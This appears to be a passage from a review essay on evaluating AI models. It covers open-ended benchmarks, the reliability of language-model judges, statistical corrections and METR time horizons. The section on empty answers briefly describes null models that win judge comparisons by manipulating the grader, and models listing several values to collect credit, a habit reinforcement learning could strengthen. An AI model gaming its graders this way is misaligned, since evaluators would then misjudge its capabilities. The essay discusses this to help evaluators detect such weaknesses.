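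Jaffe and Sherburn avoid the need for graders by choosing problems with a clear numerical score. Researchers often have no such score, so the team also made "messy" versions of four problems, in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see the score. Still, a model that needs half as much computing time as an expert on a problem with a clear score may lose that lead when the problem is messier.

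A good result can also come from poor method. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. TasteVal penalises skipping these checks only if it leads to a worse result within the 40 hours, but in a published study it could produce a false finding.

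TasteVal provides little evidence about originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 solutions submitted by the tested models. None contained a genuinely new component, and neither did any of the human solutions. Perhaps 40 hours on a well-defined problem leaves little reason to invent anything. If so, the test can't show whether models are less inventive than people.

It also gives the model a problem to work on, although choosing a good problem is a large part of research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that skill by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error on 60% is about 10 points, so the model was below the human level and only just distinguishable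 from chance. However, nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right.

### Unsolved problems

Some tests use questions that nobody has answered. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand.

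Any success is new mathematics, but failure is harder to interpret, because a problem that no model solves might be only slightly too hard, or it might be hopeless. The method also depends on a proof checker such as Lean. Open questions in ethics or history have no equivalent, so evaluators still have to rely on expert judgement.

Even in mathematics, a correct proof can be badly written or fail to cite earlier work adequately. First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine. Ten problems are too few to be sure that ProofCouncil is better. The experts also found faults that a count of solved problems would have missed. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative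 average marks for their writing.

### Work that a client would accept

Outside mathematics, an evaluator can ask whether a customer would pay for the result. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D models, animations and architectural designs. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July 2026 results. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

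The best system managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50, which may explain part of its lead. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6% and still been well ahead of the other models.

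GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index but won or tied 84.9% of comparisons against professionals on GDPval, even though people graded both. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and more visual and technical design, where a single fault in a file can make the whole delivery useless. Each figure depends on which jobs the evaluators collected, so neither describes "real work" in general.

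The reviewers in the Remote Labor Index are also only predicting what a client would accept. Epoch AI can judge more directly, because it tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and knows what it would accept from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the organisation's rubric. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November test of six models, including those two, in which none met the standard for an employee. That result is highly relevant to Epoch, but an employer with different work and standards might reach another verdict.

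## Whether a language model can stand in for expert graders

Expert grading is slow and hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decision tasks for European executives, favours human evaluation for open-ended work. It also notes that a second group of experts would produce different numbers, and that newer models become harder to add as the original experts become unavailable. On GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour. A language model works far faster and can regrade every old answer whenever a new model comes out. Many rubric and comparison benchmarks already use model judges, so their scores are reliable only if the judges' verdicts are.

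### How a model judge reaches a verdict

The method became popular with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which used GPT-4 to grade answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, according to the summary in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026). A typical procedure today has up to five steps:

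1. The evaluator writes a prompt with the task, the answer or answers, and the standard to apply.
2. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, which a program can read.
3. In a comparison, the evaluator swaps the two answers and asks again.
4. The evaluator may put the same question to the judge several times and take the majority verdict.
5. The evaluator may also ask a panel of different models and let them vote.

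*TrustJudge* (2025) prints a full prompt for comparing two answers. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and consider the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must give a verdict of A, B or C, where C means a tie. The prompt also instructs it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but this doesn't guarantee that it will.

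A judge can also score a single answer, but a longer scale doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites a test in which GPT-4 marked answers out of ten. Compared with human marks, its scores fell into only three groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. Many evaluators therefore ask for a yes or no on each criterion.

Swapping the order of the answers corrects for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a model whose answers always come first appears to lead by 147 Elo points. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) showed their judges each pair of medical answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the choice flipped. This removes the false lead, but a judge whose choice often flips will produce many ties and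 little information.

Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts reduces errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a judge reaches the right verdict on a given answer in 80% of attempts, the majority of three attempts is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. If the judge misunderstands the answer in the same way every time, voting doesn't correct the error. A panel of different models can reduce such errors if the models make different mistakes. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' panel of three models agreed with clinicians about as well as its best member did alone.

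### Why the agreement figures differ so much

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing how often it agrees with experts to how often experts agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader, which Patwardhan and colleagues built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The 5-point gap is larger than it looks because even a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the difference between two verdicts. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50% and the experts scored 20.8 points above it, so the automated grader's margin was about three-quarters of the experts'.

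Agreement also rises when one side usually wins. For every model in the original study, experts preferred the professional's work in more than half of the comparisons. A grader that always chose the professional, without examining the work, would therefore have agreed with the experts more than half the time, and more often on weak models. This is presumably part of why Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement, including agreement between experts, was highest on the least capable models.

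Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as Scott's π, (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. For kappa, C is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their failure rates. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and their kappa will be 0.

HealthBench uses another measure, macro-F1, to compare verdicts on single criteria. F1 is calculated once for "met" and once for "not met":

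F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

For "met", TP is the number of criteria the grader correctly marks as met, FP the number it wrongly marks as met, and FN the number of met criteria it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* explains that this makes the rarer verdict count as much as the common one. Suppose 80 of 100 criteria are met and a grader marks all 100 as met. Its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, because its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

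*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with each other on 3,000 physician-graded examples from HealthBench, with macro-F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.681. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found the reverse on 52 of the English cases, where physicians scored 0.728 with each other and the model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 with them.

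When physicians often disagree, matching them is also a low standard for a judge. On the Japanese cases, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. If all mistakes are independent and equally likely on every criterion, each physician is right only about 86% of the time, and so is a judge that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

*JHealthBench-L* also shows why the direction of a judge's errors matters. Compared with the final labels, which settled the physicians' disagreements, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an F1 of 0.824. Its scores for whole cases were off by 22.6 points on average, about the same as the 23.5-point difference between two physicians. However, they were also 19.2 points too low on average, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. Grading more cases would average out random disagreement but not this bias. If the judge lowers every model's score by the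 same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but the scores are far too low.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It is a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts and scans, with about 71 criteria per task. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, looks at the rendered pages and runs code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas. In a test on 50 deliverables, it agreed with human experts on 96.2% of criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Correcting for chance agreement of 57.6% gives a kappa of (0.962 − 0.576)/(1 − 0.576), or 0.91, for the judge and the experts.

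| Test | What the grader decides | Judge with experts | Experts with each other | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two deliverables is better | 65.7% | 70.8% | Agreement, with ties counting half |
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | Whether a reply meets a criterion | 0.707 | 0.681 | Macro-F1 |
| MKA | Whether a file meets a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% | Agreement |

The human experts also agreed far more often on MKA, so the main reason for the difference can't be that GPT-6 Luna is newer than the other judges. MKA's experts had already made the difficult judgements when they wrote the rubric, and its criteria mostly state a value, a tolerance or a required field. Checking whether a cell contains the right total is much easier than deciding which of two reports a client would prefer.

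Even so, an error rate of 3.8% over 71 criteria means about 2.7 wrong verdicts per deliverable, which is one reason Singh and colleagues don't use all-pass scoring. Their test also concentrated on the more heavily weighted criteria, so agreement on minor formatting checks could differ.

Tasks at the other extreme require the grader to interpret what somebody meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. When one speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model inferred that the speaker was astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave it 2 for faithfulness because the astonishment was "not explicitly stated". The judge also gave 59 of 60 interpretations full marks for coherence. However, it picked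 out the same two weakest models as the human raters, so researchers could have used it to rule out the weakest models.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar failure in law, where a model's grades for answers to a Polish qualifying exam differed substantially from the examining committee's. Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer judges may do better, but the high agreement on MKA is not evidence of this because MKA requires so little interpretation.

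### Checking criteria in long agent work

Even a factual criterion gets harder to check when the evidence is scattered over a long record. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUVERBENCH, a test of this with 2,458 items. Each item has a model's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. 1,615 items concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and 843 concern the complete logs of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens.

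In one example, an agent had secret instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a password, the agent refused, explaining that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The grading criterion was that the agent must not reveal its instructions. A judge passed the reply because it kept the password secret, even though it revealed the rule.

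Peng and colleagues score judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria it marks as unmet. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on average.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
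| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges are close to the human reference on both kinds of work, although a different model leads on each. The human figure is probably slightly too high. Two groups labelled every item, agreed on 90.4% and then settled the rest, so any mistake both groups made became the official label, and a judge that got that item right would be marked wrong. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, which makes the test easier than real grading.

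Most of the judges' mistakes came from accepting partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion or from adding requirements that nobody had written. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.4 was lenient on research reports.

A judge's strictness can change scores a lot. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models grade the same research reports against the same 931 criteria. OpenAI's research agent scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges put Google's agent ahead of OpenAI's, but the lead was statistically significant only with Claude. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of criteria, for a kappa of just 0.53.

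The three leading judges in Peng and colleagues' test shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding logs. If these figures are the errors common to two judges as a share of all errors made by either, the overlap is still well above chance, since two independent judges with error rates of 10% would share about 5%. A panel of different models could therefore correct some mistakes, though fewer than a panel of independent judges would. Peng and colleagues didn't test such a panel. They tested only repeated votes by the same model, which helped up to about three to five votes.

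They also found that checking several criteria at once isn't worthwhile on long logs. With four or five criteria in one request, every judge they tried did worse on coding logs, often by more than 10 points. Stricter wording in the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on those logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These comparisons used a fifth of the items, or about 170 coding criteria, so smaller differences mean little. But evaluators clearly can't assume that a prompt that works for one judge will suit another.

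### Length, self-preference and empty answers

The effect of length on a grade is hard to test fairly, because a longer answer may be better. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained several medical models that gave longer answers than the original models. One of them, based on the Swiss model Apertus-70B, scored 49.3% on HealthBench, up from the original's 39.4%. OpenAI's length adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points below that. It lowered the scores to 40.3% and 35.7%, leaving less than half of the gain. Two of the six models they trained scored above their originals before the adjustment and below them after it.

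Those figures show how rubrics reward length. For side-by-side comparisons, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues calculated the correlation between a judge's preference and the relative length of the two answers. When the answers came from two similar medical models, the correlation was 0.13 for one judge and 0.14 for another. For some other pairs it was near zero, and in one case it was −0.14, so these judges did not simply reward length. But these correlations can't distinguish bias toward length from a justified preference for fuller answers. Testing for bias would require padding an answer without adding content and checking whether the verdict changed.

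Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work, is similarly hard to identify. GDPval's grader agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that it favoured models from its own family. But a judge that can't solve a mathematics problem may write a wrong answer and then prefer it to another model's correct one. This may be favouritism, or the judge may mistake the wrong answer for a correct one whoever wrote it.

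*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* separates self-preference from poor judging by giving the judge another model's wrong answer in place of its own. If the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the 15-point difference counts as self-preference. With this baseline, much of the self-preference reported in earlier work may turn out to be poor judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found that the style of an answer and the data used in the judge's later training both affect how strong self-preference is.

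Most evaluators choose a judge from another company. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI judge to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that the judge favoured OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models. Astra's ranking is weak evidence, since it might have been further behind with a neutral judge.

The choice of judge can decide the result. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared one of their smaller models with the original it came from. Their model won 34% of comparisons when Qwen3.8-27B was the judge, 50% with Gemma-4-31B and 71% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. The panel's majority vote put the two models level, even though two of the three judges clearly favored opposite models.

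Model judges sometimes give high marks to answers that don't attempt the task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, cites a paper titled *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks: Null Models Achieve High Win Rates*. A null model returns the same text whatever the question is. If that text can win comparisons, it must do so by influencing the judge, since it contains no answer.

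A model can also benefit from a judge's weaknesses in subtler ways, without a deliberate attack. On MKA, the judge wrongly passed some answers because it credited an alternative value in the file when the model's final answer was wrong. A model that lists several possible totals could benefit from this error, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit if it earned more reward. An evaluator can look for such weaknesses by submitting an empty file, a fixed irrelevant text and an answer that lists every plausible value. The judge isn't ready for use if any of these scores higher than an honest attempt.

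### Grading a model stronger than the judge

Benchmarks are most useful for new models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how poorly a judge can evaluate such models when it has to rely on its own answers.

A judge that grades models against its own answers can rank the better model lower, because it marks correct answers wrong wherever it is mistaken. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, A agrees with it 15 times and B 5 times, so the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85.

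With more than two possible answers, the reversal is usually only partial, because two wrong answers can differ. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The judge was right 79% of the time, and it scrambled the order of the ten best models without fully reversing it.

A judge that usually agrees with the truth can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees on a share r of answers for every model, its errors could inflate one model's score by 1 − r and lower another's by as much. In the worst case, the judge can reliably order only models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. The worst case is unlikely, because judges tend to make similar errors on similar models. But leading models are often only a few points apart, so even a modest difference in the judge's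 errors could change their order.

How much this matters depends on whether the judge has to solve the task in order to grade it. A judge with a reference answer usually doesn't, which probably explains why references made such a difference in Chandak and colleagues' test. MKA's rubrics serve the same purpose for files. A judge can check whether a file's total matches the one in the rubric, even if it couldn't have calculated that total itself. Singh and colleagues didn't even give the judge the source documents.

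A rubric helps a judge only with what the experts who wrote it foresaw. If a stronger model finds a better method or notices an error in the source documents, a judge with a fixed rubric may mark it down. A weak judge has to rely on its own knowledge for anything the experts didn't foresee, so Dorner and colleagues' argument applies in those cases.

Graded examples can also help a judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on university students' chemistry answers. It matched the human graders on 78.0% of criteria, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. In earlier research, RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, had reached 86.8% after training on the graders' marks. But a judge trained this way may go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask whether such judges still work on answers from newer models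 and on unfamiliar questions.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct its scores. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If p is the true share of good answers, the judge's observed pass rate is

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

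Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 60% of a model's answers. The true rate of good answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. As a check, if 50 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes 45 of them and 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a total of 60.

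The correction makes little difference on MKA. The judge wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that experts passed (a sensitivity of 0.979) and wrongly passed 7.1% of those they failed (a specificity of 0.929). Correcting for these errors changes Claude Fable 5.2's score from 73.3% to 72.9%. The correction is more useful when most mistakes go in the same direction. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the web pages cited in Google's AI summaries supported the statements citing them. They checked 100 statements by hand and disagreed with the classifier on 19, including 16 where it had missed support that was there. They therefore treated the classifier's raw figure as a lower bound and corrected it, which gave an estimate of 56.7%.

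The correction fails when the judge is barely better than guessing, because the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is then close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points.

The corrected estimate is also imprecise when the expert sample is small. Suppose experts label 100 randomly chosen answers, and half are good. If the judge has the error rates from the example above, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if the judge has graded a million other answers. The experts' own pass rate on those 100 answers has a margin of only 10 points, so in this case the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge.

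Error rates measured once, even on a large sample, may not hold for every new model, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Suppose the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.9 but its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5 on a new model whose true rate is 50%. The judge passes 70% of the model's answers, and the old correction turns that into 67%. The evaluator would report progress when the new model had only become more convincing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows different error rates for different groups of answers, but the evaluator still has to find out the rates for the new model.

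A safer approach is to have experts label a random sample of each new model's answers and measure the judge's average error on that sample. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. On another 100 of the model's answers, the judge passes 62 and the experts pass 51. The judge's pass rate is 11 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 49%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. With the judge from the example, the estimate's margin of error is about 8.5 points, and weighting the judge's verdicts optimally reduces it to 7.7. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 160 expert labels to get the same precision.

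Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this saving. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of expert labels needed falls by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, that factor can't exceed 2. So for a model at the frontier, a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. In their experiments, the saving was usually smaller.

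The limit doesn't apply to MKA, where the judge grades about 96% of criteria correctly and the best model meets only 73%. These error rates imply a correlation of about 0.91 between the judge's labels and the experts', which would make each expert label worth about six labels used without the judge. A good rubric therefore saves experts far more grading than a clever correction does, though writing it takes them time.

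All of these methods also need trustworthy labels. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's verdict first tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong, so experts have to grade before they see the judge's verdict. The sample should also include hard cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked their judges only on pairs of answers where every clinician had agreed, and error rates from such a sample would understate the judges' errors on the other pairs. Where experts disagree because their standards differ, there is no true rate, and these methods can only estimate the rate that a particular group of experts would have given.

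### What would settle the question

The existing studies don't test current models on tasks that need substantial judgement, where model judges would be most useful. MKA tests current models, but on criteria that need little interpretation. GDPval requires more judgement, but the published comparison between its grader and its experts dates from 2025. In a convincing test, the judge would grade answers from models newer and stronger than itself on tasks that need judgement, and several experts would grade every answer without seeing the judge's verdict.

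A test of whether a language model can replace expert graders would have to compare rankings as well as single verdicts. The evaluators could split the experts into two panels and compare how each panel ranks the models being evaluated. If the language model judge's ranking matched each panel's as closely as the panels' rankings matched each other, the judge could replace a panel for choosing between those models. The result should hold for each model separately, since an average could hide that the judge is harsh on one developer's models and lenient on another's.

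Whether a model qualifies as a judge also depends on the pass mark. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a judge if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the human reviewers' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the reviewers' average. The second rule makes it easier for a judge to pass in a smaller study, because the interval is wider. A better rule would require the whole interval to lie above a minimum that the evaluators set beforehand.

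A language model judge can agree with the experts when both are wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) casts doubt on whether human labels are always a reliable standard. Evaluators could add answers with planted faults, such as a contract with one missing clause or a treatment plan with a dangerous dose, and count how many the judge and the experts each miss. This would test both against known faults, and might show that the judge is better at catching some kinds of error.

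Such a test would need about 2,000 comparisons to measure agreement of around 70% to within 2 percentage points. If three experts each spent an hour on every comparison, that would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators would also have to repeat at least part of the test for each new generation of models, because a judge that can spot current models' mistakes may miss the mistakes that later models make.

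## Whether open-ended tests last longer and show something new

Open-ended tests are expensive to run, and using a model as the judge doesn't remove the expense because experts have to keep checking the judge. The expense would be easier to justify if these tests took longer to saturate than checkable ones or revealed something about models that checkable tests miss.

### Why comparing formats is not enough

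Akhtar and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks were no less durable than those with written answers. This doesn't show whether tests without checkable answers last longer, because models also write their own answers on many mathematics and programming tests that a script can grade. The average for written-answer benchmarks could hide a difference between the two kinds. For example, if 21 of the 31 benchmarks in that group had checkable answers and 12 of those were saturated, compared with 3 of the other 10, the saturation rates would be 57% and 30%. The rate for the whole group would still be 48%, the same as for all 60 benchmarks.

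Majumdar instead grouped benchmarks by task (code, mathematics, question answering and writing) and compared each one's best score with its saturation index. All but one of the writing benchmarks had a high index, meaning that the leading models had similar scores, but most of these benchmarks had best scores well below the maximum. Every mathematics benchmark with a high index had a nearly perfect best score. Among the question-answering benchmarks, models did well on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and their scores were not very close together. Their scores on Natural Questions and QuAC, which Majumdar describes as more ambiguous, were close together but well below the maximum.

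The index may account for some of this pattern, because its formula assumes more noise in the middle of the scale than near the top. On a test with 1,000 items, scores of 60% and 58% give an index of 0.97, while 99% and 97% give 0.72. The same 2-point gap therefore makes a test look more saturated when models do moderately well. But the formula is the same for mathematics and writing, so it can't explain why no mathematics benchmark had scores bunched in the middle of the scale.

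Majumdar takes the low plateaus on writing tests as a sign of missing context that nobody could supply, such as a reader's taste. As with the bakery slogans, though, missing context would keep scores low only if the grading demanded one particular answer.

Disagreement among graders would produce a similar plateau. An evaluator could check for this by having a second panel grade the same answers. If the two panels reject different answers, much of the shortfall is noise, but if they reject the same ones, either the answers have faults or the graders share a preference.

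The leading models may also have been about equally good at writing when the scores were collected. In that case, the plateau would be ordinary stagnation, and the next generation of models would score higher. Distinguishing this from a permanent limit requires scores from later models.

### Open-ended tests over time

Law is a useful test case because people have long thought of it as a matter of expert judgement. LAB, a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, consists of realistic legal tasks for AI agents. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd links the two figures to separate leaderboards run by the testing firm Vals AI, one labelled "v1", so changes in the test may explain part of the rise.

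Even if the test stayed the same, a jump from 0% to 16% could come from a fairly small improvement in the quality of the work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model must meet all of them to complete it. A model that meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, will complete about 1% of tasks. At 91%, it will complete about 15%. The first model would look useless and the second promising, although the second meets only 11 more criteria in every hundred.

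Scores on other open-ended tests have risen at a similar pace. The best score on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months, and the best published result against professionals on GDPval went from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven. None of these tests had reached its ceiling at those scores, but results had covered most of the range of GDPval's comparison with professionals within a year of its release. GPQA Diamond, which has a multiple-choice answer key, lasted nearly three years. These few cases give little reason to expect open-ended tests to last longer. How much room a test has left probably depends more on how hard its tasks were at release than on whether they had an answer key.

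The way evaluators grade open-ended tests may also make the tests saturate sooner. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench II, whose creators turn facts and inferences from experts' survey articles into detailed grading criteria. A system must reconstruct that content from other sources. The paper points out that this provisionally turns an open task into a set of checkable conditions. The benchmark doesn't test whether a system could ask a better question than the one the experts chose.

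Developers can use the same kind of criteria to train models, as several of the rubric studies did. If Wei is right that models improve fastest where checking is easy, a benchmark with a quick and reliable rubric will saturate sooner. Tests that remain slow and difficult to grade are the most likely to last, but they are also the hardest to run for each new model.

### Whether relative scores escape saturation

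Comparisons between models have no maximum score, but they can still stop separating the best models if graders can't tell those models' answers apart.

Suppose graders notice a real difference in one pair of answers out of five and choose at random in the rest. A new model that wins every pair with a visible difference will win 60% of comparisons, which puts it 70 Elo points ahead. If graders notice a difference in only one pair out of twenty, the lead shrinks to 17 points, which is smaller than the margins of error at the top of GDPval-AA. More comparisons would narrow those margins, but a difference that small might not matter to anyone using the models.

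The GDPval paper suggests replacing the opponent with a stronger one. This helps when the old opponent loses almost every time, but not when graders can't distinguish good work from slightly better work. Those graders would need more time, more expertise or harder tasks.

For some kinds of work, that point still seems far off. Todd cites side-by-side ratings of creative writing on Text Arena, a public voting site. The best models' ratings there have risen steadily, except for a dip with Claude Opus 4.8. This shows that voters keep preferring newer models, but it doesn't measure how good the stories are.

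### Wider gaps, but nearly the same order

Open-ended tasks might still be better at separating models while they last. *Φ-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can engineer the infrastructure that language models run on. It has three kinds of task, which its creators order by how open-ended they are, and reports percentage scores for eight models:

| Kind of task | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
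|---|---|---|---|
| KFC (least open-ended) | 16.1 | 37.2 | 21.1 |
| LHI | 11.5 | 21.6 | 10.2 |
| E2EO (most open-ended) | 2.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 |

*Φ-Bench* attributes the wide spread in the last row to open-endedness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 2.0 accounts for some of it, but the other seven models still range from 20.4 to 62.9. However, the middle group has the narrowest gap of the three, so the spread doesn't grow steadily as tasks become more open. These are also engineering tasks, so a program can measure the result even when a model has a lot of freedom in how it works.

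All eight models rank in the same order on the second and third kinds of task, and on the first, only Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max swap places. The open-ended tasks made the differences between models easier to see, but didn't show that any model was better or worse than the other tasks had indicated. To show something new, a test has to produce results that differ from those of existing tests by more than noise, or show that a high score on another test doesn't mean what people thought.

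### What a time horizon measures

The nonprofit evaluator METR is well known for a chart that measures ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. One way to write the curve is

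P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours.

In a note on METR's website, one of the original paper's main authors explains that the figure is the amount of human labour a model can replace at that success rate. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster. The author also warns that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen.

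A set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure, even though the horizon itself has no maximum. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set was nearly saturated again by March. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Too few tasks were long enough to show where the model began to fail.

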